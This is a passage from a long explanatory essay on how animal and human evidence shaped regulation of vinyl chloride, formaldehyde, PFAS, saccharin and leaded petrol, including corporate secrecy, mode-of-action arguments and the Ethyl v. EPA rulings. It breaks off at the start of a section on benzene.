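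Accounts differ on what the companies then told NIOSH. Clark wrote that they revealed the 250 ppm result at a meeting on 17 July 1973. Soffritti and colleagues, and Sass and colleagues, say that the industry mentioned Viola's 30,000 ppm at this meeting and left out Maltoni's 250 ppm. The second account fits better with CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (February 1974), to which NIOSH contributed. In it, federal scientists wrote that the doses in the Italian animal experiments were far above anything likely in industry. That was true of Viola's experiment, but scientists who knew about the 250 ppm result are unlikely to have written it. They seem to have been raising an honest objection that the companies could have answered.

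Maltoni had in fact described his early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, but regulators do not seem to have noticed.

Much of the account of the companies' secrecy comes from Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, the historians who also wrote about leaded petrol, and Markowitz has testified for workers suing the industry. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* describes how twenty chemical companies hired another historian to accuse the pair of unethical conduct. The criticisms it reports were mostly about the review of their book before publication, selective quotation and loose use of the word "industry". Clark had already written in 1975 that the companies kept the European discovery confidential, so that central fact doesn't depend on the two historians. The Nation also quotes a 1973 document from the trade association's files, whose writer worried that an internal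 legal memo "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy".

### Why four deaths were enough

On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH that three workers from its Louisville plant had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. The animals had developed the same cancer. A fourth case followed within days. All four men had worked for at least 14 years in a section that employed about 270 people.

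The United States had about 25 such cases a year. At that rate, 270 people followed from the first diagnosis in September 1967 to the last in December 1973 would be expected to have about 0.0002 cases. Even if staff turnover had put ten times as many people at risk, the expected number would be 0.002, and the four actual cases would be about 2,000 times that. No confounding factor or statistical fluke could plausibly explain such a large excess. The men also had no history of exposure to the two established causes of the disease, arsenic and a radioactive dye once used in X-rays.

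If the gas had instead caused four extra cases of a cancer that ten of these workers were expected to get anyway, Creech would have had no reason to call anybody. Chance alone would produce fourteen or more cases about 14% of the time.

Later studies of vinyl chloride workers come close to testing this, because the gas also gave rodents tumours in other organs, including the lung and, in rats, the brain. Falk and Steenland report these figures for 3,635 exposed workers at one American plant. The relative risks compare the workers with the general population.

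| Cause of death | Deaths | Relative risk | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer (all types) | 14 | 3.33 | 2.02 to 5.21 |
| Brain cancer | 10 | 1.45 | 0.79 to 2.48 |
| Lung cancer | 80 | 1.15 | 0.95 to 1.39 |

The lung figure is compatible with no effect, but also with more than 20 extra deaths, which would be more than all the liver cancers in the table.

Comparing workers with the general population also tends to hide an effect, a flaw these studies share with the American Tobacco Company's studies of its own employees. An early industry study reported that vinyl workers died at only 75% of the rate of American men. It included people hired a year or two earlier and missed about three quarters of those with the longest exposure. When Joseph Wagoner counted only workers first exposed more than 15 years earlier, he found 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

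Brain cancer has been in dispute ever since. In 1988 Richard Doll, who had helped to establish the danger of smoking, pooled four studies and found 29 brain cancer deaths where 19.5 were expected. He judged the excess not statistically significant, which was narrowly correct, since the lower end of the 95% interval works out at 0.99, just below the 1 that would mean no excess. He did not disclose that the chemical industry's trade association had commissioned the review and given £12,000 to his Oxford college. In 1991 an industry-sponsored study found 23 deaths where 12.8 were expected. Two years later, two of its four authors retracted the conclusion and suggested that doctors might diagnose brain cancer more thoroughly in industrial workers.

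Sass and colleagues regard this history as suppression. Price (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, replied for the trade association that recent studies show only a weak link with cancers outside the liver. The association had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Falk and Steenland, who worked for the US government, had also concluded that the risk was probably limited to angiosarcoma. Thirty years of human evidence had not settled which cancers vinyl chloride causes.

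### What the deaths added

On 5 April 1974, ten weeks after Goodrich's call, the deaths led the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to cut the limit to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Maltoni's results in rats had not led to a cut. Huff (2008), in a review of Devra Davis's book *The Secret History of the War on Cancer*, stresses that nobody had required the industry to change anything until it had verified human cancers.

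But nobody had good records of how much vinyl chloride the men had breathed, so their deaths could not show how low the limit should be. The evidence for that again came from animals. Days after the emergency rule, the trade association's own contract laboratory reported angiosarcoma in mice at 50 ppm, and in October OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm. The manufacturers went to court, arguing that no witness could say whether low levels were safe or unsafe. Clark agreed that the evidence was incomplete, writing that "the factual finger points, it does not conclude", and upheld the limit. The industry had predicted costs of up to $90 billion, but a later analysis put them at $278 million.

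The number of deaths caused by the wait is harder to estimate. The first Louisville victim was diagnosed in September 1967, the year Viola began his experiment, so human cases had begun before the animal result, though they were recognized only after it. Among the first 64 cases worldwide, the median time from first exposure to diagnosis was 21 years. When Viola reported his results in May 1970, one of the four Louisville men was dead, two were already ill, and the fourth had worked with PVC for more than 20 years. Action on the report would probably have come too late for all four.

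In 1961, before anybody suspected cancer, Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm because vinyl chloride had damaged the livers of rats and rabbits. Following that recommendation might have saved some lives. A world register had counted 173 deaths by October 1993, and Falk and Steenland think the risk is concentrated in people exposed to more than 50 ppm for at least a year.

### Formaldehyde: a good argument about the curve

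Manufacturers use formaldehyde, a pungent gas, in glues for plywood and particleboard, and embalmers use it to preserve bodies. This time the industry disclosed the harmful results itself. In October 1979 the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, which chemical companies had founded and funded, told federal agencies that rats in its long-term study were developing nasal cancer. James Swenberg and colleagues published the interim results in 1980, and William Kerns and colleagues published the full results in *Carcinogenicity of Formaldehyde in Rats and Mice after Long-Term Inhalation Exposure* (1983).

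The experimenters exposed about 240 rats at each dose for six hours a day, five days a week, for two years. The table's last column shows how many cancers there would be if risk were proportional to dose, calculated from the number at the top dose.

| Formaldehyde in air (ppm) | Rats with squamous cancer of the nose | Number expected if risk were proportional to dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
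| 2.0 | 0 | 14 |
| 5.6 | 2 | 40 |
| 14.3 | 103 | 103 |

Between the two higher doses, the concentration increased about 2.5-fold and the number of cancers about 50-fold, so a straight line does not fit the data. Industry scientists argued that the top dose was so irritating that it killed the lining of the nose, and that cancer arose as the surviving cells divided rapidly to replace it. A second rat experiment, published in 1996, supported this explanation. Cancer again rose steeply above 6 ppm, and the rats' nasal cells divided fastest where and when tumours were most common. The body also makes its own formaldehyde, so some exposure is unavoidable and evidently tolerable. This part of the dose argument has good scientific support.

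The argument about noses also has some support. Rats breathe only through the nose, so nearly all the gas is absorbed there, while people also breathe through the mouth. Mice had only two nasal cancers at 14.3 ppm, and a likely reason is that they breathe much less when the gas irritates them. But people who breathe through the mouth still inhale the gas, so mouth breathing could move the damage to another part of the airway rather than prevent it.

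Neither argument justified leaving exposures as they were. In 1980 American workers could legally breathe an average of 3 ppm over a working day, with short peaks of up to 10 ppm. Two rats got cancer at less than twice that average. The lack of cancers at 2 ppm was reassuring, but with 240 animals it is compatible with a true risk of up to 1.2%, which would be very high for a workforce. A critic could accept the curve and still conclude that the limit was too close to its steep part.

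The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nonetheless decided in February 1982 that the rat cancers did not warrant priority action under the law on toxic substances, but it reversed that decision two years later. A court struck down a separate ban on formaldehyde foam insulation in 1983. OSHA cut the workplace limit to 1 ppm in 1987 and to 0.75 ppm in 1992. OSHA acted before the human evidence of cancer was strong, which it had not done with vinyl chloride.

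That evidence came slowly. The US National Cancer Institute followed some 26,000 workers at ten plants, and its first report, in 1986, found little evidence that formaldehyde was causing cancer deaths among them. A longer follow-up, published by Michael Hauptmann and colleagues in 2004, found that eight workers had died of cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper throat behind the nose. This was about twice the expected number, and the risk was higher among workers with higher peak exposures. Most of the deaths were among workers at a single plant in Connecticut, so something else there might have caused them. A British study of 14,000 men had found one such death where two were expected.

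In June 2004, nearly 25 years after the first rat results, IARC weighed these studies with others and classified formaldehyde as carcinogenic to humans.

Nasopharyngeal cancer is rare in the United States, with fewer than one case per 100,000 people a year, but its rarity was not enough to give a quick answer because the relative risk was about 2, compared with several thousand in Louisville. Eight deaths were also too few for a detailed analysis. The worker studies eventually identified a different cancer site from the one in rats and raised the possibility of leukaemia, which the rat studies had not suggested. IARC accepted the link with leukaemia in 2009. Many toxicologists still doubt it, because inhaled formaldehyde reacts where it first touches tissue and hardly reaches the bone marrow.

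The dispute over formaldehyde's dose-response curve has never ended. In August 2024 the EPA completed an assessment it had first issued as a draft in 2010, which called formaldehyde carcinogenic to humans and extrapolated the risk in a straight line to low doses. In January 2025 it found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk in many uses. That December, under a new administration, it proposed to drop the straight-line extrapolation and assume that a level low enough to prevent irritation would also prevent cancer. It took comments on the proposal into February 2026. The assumption is a reasonable reading of the rat data for nasal cancer, but it is weaker for leukaemia, because nobody knows how formaldehyde would cause leukaemia or can say that the same threshold applies.

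### PFAS: what DuPont and 3M knew by 1981

PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down. 3M made one of them, C8 (also called PFOA), and DuPont used it to produce Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 internal documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont. The collection is small and an opponent of DuPont assembled it, but many of the documents are the company's own laboratory and medical reports.

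The animal warnings began in 1961, when DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses and advised handling the materials "with extreme care". A company note from 1970 described C8 as highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 DuPont's laboratory again found enlarged livers in rats, and two dogs died two days after swallowing a single dose of 450 milligrams. The dogs' deaths are weaker evidence than they sound, because a person drinking two litres of water a day with one microgram of C8 per litre would need more than 600 years to take in that much.

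The animal results may also have understated the danger. By 1981 the companies knew that male rats got rid of half their C8 in seven to nine days. By 1994 DuPont put the figure for people at one and a half to three years. As in the simple model for lead, slower removal means that the amount in the body settles at a higher level, so the same daily dose per kilogram would leave a person with roughly 60 to 160 times as much C8 as a male rat. This difference suggested that the risk to people was higher than the rat results implied, whereas people who object that animals are not people usually mean that animal results exaggerate the risk.

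DuPont also had evidence from its workers. In 1978 its plant doctor was "disturbed" by slightly raised liver test results in 60% of 31 exposed employees, though he thought the group too small to prove anything. In another comparison, enzymes were raised nearly four times as often in people working near Teflon as in other staff. The company had two laboratories analyse the samples, adopted the more permissive of their definitions of normal, and decided there was no conclusive evidence of an occupational problem.

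Then 3M found eye changes in the foetuses of rats given C8, and DuPont asked about its employees' pregnancies. Two of eight babies had eye or face defects. If about 3% of all babies have a serious defect, two or more babies in a group of eight would have one by chance about 2% of the time. The two cases were a strong reason to investigate further, especially since the rats had eye changes too, but eight births cannot establish a cause.

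DuPont moved women out of areas where they would be exposed to C8. In April 1981, an answer sheet prepared for employees said the company knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". The word "caused" may make that statement literally defensible, but employees did not learn about the two babies. In a joint communication the year before, DuPont and 3M had compared C8's toxicity with that of table salt. 3M's medical director did disclose in print that fluorochemicals had built up in workers' blood, but added that they had caused no ill effects.

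Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies mainly kept quiet, and did less than the tobacco industry to manufacture doubt. The companies did not need to demand proof of harm in people while few outsiders knew of a possible harm. That demand came later, when DuPont was under public pressure and an executive urged the EPA to announce that "there are no human health effects known to be caused by PFOA".

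### Sixty-nine thousand people

Residents near Washington Works sued DuPont in 2002 over C8 in their drinking water. The settlement paid for the kind of human study that the companies had not done. In 2005 and 2006, the C8 Health Project collected medical histories and blood from 69,030 people who had drunk the contaminated water for at least a year, as Stephanie Frisbee and colleagues described in *The C8 Health Project* (2009). Their typical C8 level was about six times the national level. Almost everyone in America has some C8 in their blood, so, as with lead, researchers had no unexposed comparison group, but they could compare residents with each other because exposure varied greatly within the area.

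Three epidemiologists whom both sides had accepted then judged which diseases C8 had more likely than not contributed to. In 2011 and 2012 they reported probable links with kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. They found no probable link with birth defects, so the largest study available has not confirmed the fear that led DuPont to move the women. DuPont should still have told its employees about the two babies, because in 1981 neither they nor the company could know what later research would find.

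The community study provided evidence that animal tests could not. C8 tends to lower cholesterol in rodents, but residents with higher C8 levels tended to have higher cholesterol. DuPont's laboratory had linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats by 1990, but those tumours were benign, and most testicular cancers in men arise from a different type of cell. Even with the community study, the evidence of cancer in people was not conclusive. IARC rated it as limited when it placed C8 in its top category in 2023, and relied on animal tumours together with biological changes in exposed people.

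### Who supplied the human evidence

The human evidence on vinyl chloride came from the men who cleaned the reactors, and the evidence on formaldehyde came mostly from factory workers and embalmers. The evidence on C8 came from DuPont's employees and then from families who drank the local water. Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to these chemicals to test for harm, so a policy of waiting for human evidence relies on people being exposed without the explanation, monitoring or right to withdraw that a volunteer would have.

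Workers can accept a job's risks only if they know about them. When companies decided to X-ray vinyl chloride workers' hands in 1966, a Monsanto official expected a doctor to "prepare these people with an adequate story". Goodrich asked a doctor at another of its plants to look for the bone disease "as quietly as possible". People outside the chemical plants were exposed too. Manufacturers used vinyl chloride as the propellant in hairspray until the mid-1970s, and hairdressers breathed it in small rooms. The Nation reported three decades later that nobody had studied whether beauty parlour workers had more cancer.

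The residents near Washington Works had already been exposed to C8 when they consented to have their exposure measured. They agreed to answer questions and give blood, and each received about $400. DuPont had drafted a press statement about C8 in the groundwater in 1991, and a local water company told its customers about the chemical in 2000.

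## When the objection was right: animal results that did not apply to people

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener in common use since 1917, causes bladder cancer in rats but, as far as anyone can tell, not in people. Anyone who dismissed the rat results in the 1970s was therefore probably right. Scientists took more than twenty years to show why, and their method can be used to judge other claims that an animal result does not apply to people.

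### Saccharin

In April 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin from food, mainly diet drinks, after a Canadian study confirmed two earlier reports of cancer in test animals. After a public outcry, Congress blocked any ban that November for two years while research continued, and required a label saying that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It later extended the law several times. *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002), written for the state of California, sets out this history and the science.

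Some scientists suspected that an impurity had caused the tumours, as others had with trichloroethylene. British researchers tested saccharin without the impurity and reported, in *Ortho-toluene sulphonamide and saccharin in the promotion of bladder cancer*, that they had no evidence it was responsible and that nobody yet understood how saccharin caused the tumours. At that point, the claim that the tumours had no bearing on people was a guess, even if a good one.

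*Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners* reports that the tumours appeared only in the bladder, and only in rats that had eaten a diet of at least 1–3% sodium saccharin since soon after birth. The explanation that gained most support is that, at high doses, saccharin binds to proteins in the rat's urine, and calcium phosphate then forms solid particles that damage the lining of the bladder. The surviving cells divide rapidly to repair it. Each division is another chance for a copying error in the DNA, so tumours become more likely.

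The particles do not form in acid urine, so if this explanation is right, making the urine acid should prevent the extra cancers. Samuel Cohen and colleagues tested this by giving male rats a known bladder carcinogen for six weeks and then different diets for 72 weeks, with these results.

| Diet after the carcinogen | Rats with bladder cancer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary food | 12 of 39 |
| 5% sodium saccharin | 38 of 39 |
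| 5% sodium saccharin, plus ammonium chloride to make the urine acid | 11 of 40 |
| 4.2% saccharin in its acid form | 19 of 40 |
| 5% sodium ascorbate (a form of vitamin C) | 30 of 40 |
| 1.34% table salt | 27 of 40 |

Acid urine eliminated saccharin's effect in rats. The sodium and acid forms of saccharin become the same ion in the bladder, so the ion alone cannot explain why their effects differ. The sodium salt of vitamin C also promoted cancer in rats, as did table salt, although another experiment with more table salt found no significant increase. Sodium saccharin did not speed up cell division in the bladders of mice, hamsters or guinea pigs. In 1999 IARC concluded that the mechanism in rats does not apply to people, because their urine has a different composition.

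Studies of people supported the same conclusion. The largest compared 3,010 bladder cancer patients with 5,783 other people and found odds ratios of 0.99 for men and 1.07 for women who had ever used artificial sweeteners. Two of the best studies found small increases in risk, but in different subgroups. Nobody had adequately studied people exposed as newborns, although that was the critical period in rats.

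In May 2000 the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of likely human carcinogens, where it had been since 1981, at the request of the Calorie Control Council, an industry group. Two panels of government scientists voted 7–3 and 6–2 for removal, but the outside reviewers voted 4–3 against. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* called the decision a serious mistake and cited tumours in other organs of animals. Krowech and colleagues also found gaps in the explanation. In one experiment the bladder lining overgrew even though the rats' urine was acid, and nobody had shown that the particles form in newborn rats. Those gaps leave room for a small risk, but the human studies make a large one unlikely, so the Council was probably right despite its obvious commercial interest.

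The original warning may still have been reasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens* quotes Kenneth Olden, director of the institute that issued the list, who called the 1981 listing "a prudent, protective step". The caution also caused fairly little disruption, since saccharin stayed on sale. But officials were slow to reverse it. Companies petitioned the EPA in 2003 to stop treating saccharin as hazardous waste, and the agency did not agree until 2010, as KUNC's *Saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* reported that year.

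### A protein in male rats

The other well-known case arose indirectly from leaded petrol. In the 1980s researchers looking for substitutes for tetraethyl lead found that several promising hydrocarbons gave male rats kidney tumours, according to *Changes in male rat urinary protein profile during puberty*.

The male rat's liver makes a small protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which passes through the kidney into the urine. Kidney cells absorb some of it and break it down. Certain chemicals, such as limonene from citrus peel, attach to the protein and make it hard to break down. The protein then builds up in droplets that kill the cells, and other cells divide to replace them. As with saccharin, this repeated damage and repair can lead to tumours.

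People do not make this protein. Female rats, mice and males of a rat strain called NBR do not make it either, and chemicals that cause both the droplets and the tumours in ordinary male rats have not been shown to cause kidney tumours in any of these animals. NBR males are the most useful comparison because they show that being a male rat is not enough for these chemicals to cause tumours.

In 1991 an EPA panel advised the agency's risk assessors to disregard kidney tumours in male rats under stated conditions. *Interpretation of male rat renal tubule tumors* explains that assessors first had to examine a substantial set of data linking the tumours to a build-up of the protein α2u-globulin. For most chemicals, kidney tumours in rats would still count as a warning for people. In *α2u-Globulin Nephropathy* (1993), James Swenberg called the process one of the best understood of its kind, but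 still wanted a separate review for each chemical because the quality of the data varied so much.

*An alternative hypothesis on the role of chemically induced protein droplet* (1992) questioned the theory, arguing that some data did not fit it, that other mechanisms were plausible, and that few studies had compared the amount of droplet damage with the number of tumours at each dose. But European food-safety assessors still treated the droplet disease as specific to male rats in 2025, in *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment*.

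### The mode-of-action test

The evidence in these two cases suggests a test for anyone who wants to set an animal result aside:

1. Name the mode of action, step by step.
2. Show that each step happens in the animal, and that blocking a step prevents the harm.
3. Show that at least one step is missing in people, or too weak to matter at the doses they meet.
4. Say what finding would prove the explanation wrong.

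Alpha-2u-globulin meets these requirements well. Saccharin meets them less completely, because some steps in its mechanism remain uncertain, but it has better human evidence. IARC also recognises a third group, thyroid tumours in rodents that follow a disturbance of thyroid hormones. When human data are inadequate, IARC generally treats animal carcinogens as if they were a risk to people, but it allows for mechanisms that do not operate in people. Under this rule, anyone claiming an exception has to supply the evidence.

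The fourth requirement has led assessors to reject claims. Bromate, a by-product of disinfecting water, causes protein droplets in the kidneys of male rats but not females, which fits the theory. However, females also got kidney tumours, at only slightly lower rates, and bromate damages genes. *New aspects in deriving health-based guidance values for bromate* therefore judged the tumours suitable for estimating the risk to people. An IARC group found that the solvent 1-*tert*-butoxy-2-propanol met only some of the agency's criteria for the exception. According to *Meeting Report*, the solvent also caused liver tumours in mice, which a protein in male rats could not explain. Even a successful argument about the rat tumours would therefore not have shown that the solvent was safe.

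Once regulators accept one exception, people propose others. Old rats of both sexes often get a degenerative kidney disease, and some scientists argued that chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats only by making this disease worse. *Chemically exacerbated chronic progressive nephropathy not associated with renal tubular tumor induction* (Melnick, Burns and colleagues, 2012) checked this against 60 government cancer studies and found no association between worsened kidney disease and the tumours.

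The slogan that mice are not men does not meet the first requirement. In the phrase "wrong tissue of the wrong animal", Hockett listed differences without naming a step that tar needs to cause cancer and that people lack. A company could have proposed, for example, that an enzyme found only in mice turns tar into a carcinogen, but the tumours in rabbits and dogs would have counted against that idea. The industry made a much better argument about formaldehyde, because it named a step, the killing and regrowth of cells, and said at what doses this should happen.

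An objection that fails the test may still be true, since scientists may not have worked out the biology yet. In 1977, no objection to the saccharin results could have passed. But without evidence, a regulator cannot tell a true objection from a false one. After saccharin was delisted, the American Council on Science and Health complained that the Delaney Clause, an American law against carcinogenic food additives, "assumes that a mouse is a little man". One kind of tumour in one species was misleading in the case of saccharin, but the complaint does not hold in general, since vinyl chloride caused the same rare liver cancer in rats and in factory workers.

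### Harm that animals did not show

Differences between species can also hide a danger. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. When researchers later gave it to pregnant rats, most of the pups had normal limbs, but some rabbits and monkeys had malformed young. A safety test that used only rats would probably have missed the danger. Similarly, doctors had linked arsenic to cancer in people long before anyone could reliably produce tumours with it in animals. Clear animal results came only around 2000, from experiments that included exposure before birth.

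*Can animal data translate to innovations necessary for a new era* (Green, 2015) cites an estimate that more than 30% of drugs that pass animal safety tests prove toxic in human trials. Green is a critic of animal research, and the figure covers drug toxicity, not cancer from industrial chemicals. However, drug companies run human trials that can show when an animal result was misleading, and nobody runs such trials on solvents.

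Someone who thinks animal results tell us nothing about people should therefore not treat healthy animals as evidence that a substance is safe. The makers of leaded petrol readily cited Bureau of Mines tests in which dogs and monkeys stayed healthy.

### Counting the false alarms

If regulators often restrict harmless things, that is a good reason to demand more evidence before they act. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. The totals for each verdict were as follows.

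| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, and an expected return of a maize disease in 1971. Only saccharin and irradiation involved misleading results from animals. The vaccination campaign did the most harm. The expected flu epidemic never came, and by mid-December 1976 officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

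Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their method can't establish that. They took most of their cases from complaints about overregulation in a handful of books and reports. Their review is good evidence that those complaints were often wrong, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all regulations were needless, because the cases weren't a sample of all regulations. The share of false alarms also depends on which cases are counted. Four in 88 is under 5%, but four of the 32 cases they judged either real or false is one in eight.

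The classification can also be disputed. The risk analyst Tony Cox objected in 2007 that the criteria were so loose that a risk could count as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Some of their own choices are debatable, such as listing the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk.

A false alarm is also hard to confirm once a ban takes effect. People kept eating saccharin, so researchers could study them, and its sellers had a reason to pay for more research. The United States took cyclamate, a rival sweetener, off the market around 1970, and Hansen and Tickner still list it as undecided. Some of their undecided cases may be false alarms that nobody will ever confirm.

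### Replacing the animals

Regulators are now trying to rely less on animal tests. A 2010 European Union directive made the full replacement of live animals in research a final goal, and in 2023 the European Commission promised a plan for phasing them out of chemical safety testing. In the United States, the EPA announced in 2019 that it aimed to stop relying on tests in mammals by 2035. The Food and Drug Administration said in April 2025 that it would phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some other drugs. The replacements include human cells grown in the laboratory, automated tests of many chemicals at once, and computer models.

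Animal welfare groups support the change on ethical grounds. Carusi, who interviewed and surveyed regulators, company scientists and researchers over seven years, found that practical and scientific arguments mattered more to toxicologists. There are too many untested chemicals to put through two-year rat studies, and people are exposed to them in mixtures and at low doses. Tests on human cells also avoid some of the problems caused by differences between species.

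These methods could protect people sooner, since a quick test can flag a chemical before many have been exposed to it. They would also make it easier to check the steps of a claimed mode of action in human tissue. But critics who objected that rats differ from people can raise the same objection to cells in a dish, with some justification, because a dish has no liver, hormones or immune system.

Campaigners worry more that companies will use the results to dismiss harm seen in animals. The Pesticide Action Network complained that European pesticide regulators were already allowing this. One government scientist who develops the new methods told Carusi that toxicologists are uneasy about discarding an effect seen in an animal, even when it is not statistically significant.

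How well people are protected will depend heavily on how regulators combine the old and new evidence. Suppose an animal test and a cell test each detect 80% of harmful chemicals and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A regulator who acts when either test is positive catches 96% of the harmful chemicals and restricts 36% of the harmless ones. One who acts only when both are positive restricts just 4% of the harmless chemicals but misses 36% of the harmful ones.

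## How much proof the law required before acting

A regulator who finds an animal test convincing still needs a law that allows action on it. While the evidence is incomplete, that law has to favor either the company that wants to sell the product or the people exposed to it. American lawmakers and judges have made this choice very differently, sometimes for the same chemical.

### Food additives: cancer in animals was enough

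In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives before selling them. Until then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had needed to show that a food was unsafe. Under the new law, as EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws* explains, the manufacturer had to prove safety, defined as a reasonable certainty that no harm would result. If the evidence was incomplete, the manufacturer could not sell the additive.

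The Delaney Clause, part of the same law, went further. As worded in the U.S. Code (2013), it bars regulators from treating an additive as safe if eating it gives people or animals cancer, or if other suitable tests show that it causes cancer in either. A company can still argue that an experiment was badly done and that the additive did not cause the tumours. But if the additive did cause them, regulators may not treat it as safe, even if the company is right that the tumours have no bearing on people.

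The dye Red No. 3 is a recent example. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval under a matching clause for colourings, which Congress had added in 1960. FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3* explains that high doses gave male rats cancer through a hormonal mechanism that occurs in male rats. Studies of other animals and of people had not shown the effect. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* describes a similar case, in which the agency banned several artificial flavourings after publishing detailed calculations that they posed no risk to the public, and on that basis questions whether the clause is still worth having.

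The clause does avoid a long argument. Scientists took more than twenty years to explain why saccharin caused tumours in rats, and a rule that waited for the explanation would have let people keep eating it in the meantime, whether or not it was safe. Banning an additive without waiting makes sense for a food dye, which is easy to replace, but less sense for anything people would miss. Congress seems to have agreed, since it set the clause aside for saccharin.

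The strict rule also has a large gap. According to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe do not count as additives, and for nearly 70 years companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient qualifies and sell it without telling the FDA. A proposal reported in August 2026 could require them to notify the agency.

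### Leaded petrol: does "endanger" mean "has harmed"?

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of petrol. Ethyl and other companies sued. Ethyl argued that the law required proof that the lead in petrol, considered on its own, caused actual harm. Kehoe had offered a similar rule in 1925, but now a court would decide whether the evidence met it.

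Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case first, and two of them sided with the companies in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Judge Malcolm Wilkey held that the EPA had to find that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. This did not go as far as Ethyl wanted, and Wilkey thought it would be preposterous to ignore the lead people got from other sources. But he ruled that the agency had not met the standard, and that it could try again with better evidence.

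The full D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside, reheard the case, and upheld the lead limits by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright's argument for the majority ran roughly as follows.

1. To endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so a law against endangering them allows action before the harm happens.
2. How likely the harm has to be depends on how bad it would be.
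3. Lead poisoning is severe, and the EPA had rational grounds for finding a significant risk of it.
4. Certainty about the effects of low-level lead might come only after the damage, if it came at all.
5. So the EPA could act without proof that lead from petrol had already hurt anyone.

The first premise, that something can endanger people without harming them, is convincing. Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it untouched. Another section of the same Act required an actual "adverse effect", so Congress knew how to require one.

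The second follows from weighing the expected harm of waiting against the cost of acting early. Ethyl argued as a fallback that harm had to be probable, but a 50% threshold would be right only where the harm would be about twice as large as the cost of acting early.

Wright's reasons for the fourth premise were specific to lead. Emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, there was no unexposed group to compare people with, and ethics ruled out the experiments on humans that might have given a quick answer. Lead also came from several sources. Wright imagined someone who got 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total would be. If regulators had to judge each source in isolation, they could never act on either.

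In his best-known sentence, Wright wrote that courts "will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He limited this to cases where the law was precautionary, the evidence was hard to get, uncertain or conflicting because it lay on the frontiers of science, the rule protected public health, and the decision was an expert administrator's. Even then, the administrator could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The ruling allowed the EPA to restrict lead in petrol, but did not oblige any agency to act on early evidence.

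Wilkey, now in dissent, relied on a different view of prediction.

1. Cars had burned leaded petrol for 50 years, so any danger was a continuing one.
2. If leaded petrol was going to do harm, it should already have done some.
3. Past harm is therefore the best and "only convincing" proof of future harm.
4. The EPA had not shown past harm, so its decision was speculation.

This did not require evidence of harm to people, because Wilkey said that past harm could appear in "laboratory experimentation" as well as in practical use. Those words were not in the 1975 version.

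The second step holds only if exposure had been steady and somebody had looked properly for the effects. But exposure had been rising, and for most of those 50 years the industry had paid for nearly all the research. The third step is also too strong. Wilkey wrote that professional sports gamblers would smile at the idea of assessing risk from anything but facts. Gamblers do use facts about past games to bet on future ones, but they will also back an outsider if the payout is large enough, which is closer to Wright's position than to Wilkey's.

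Wilkey made a stronger case about the evidence itself, raising reasonable objections that bear on Wright's third premise. Everyone agreed that petrol contained lead and that too much lead in the blood was harmful. The dispute was over how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. One study found that New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. Another, of children in Newark, found no significant link between blood lead and traffic in May 1973, but found one by November, after the researchers added children with lower blood lead. Officials at other departments, who had no commercial interest, had criticised the EPA's first two health reports and never commented on the third.

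Later evidence supported the EPA, because Americans' blood lead levels fell as refiners put less lead in petrol. Researchers could observe this only because lead use had fallen, so a court that required such evidence before allowing the EPA to act might have waited a very long time.

### Benzene: human evidence from higher exposures

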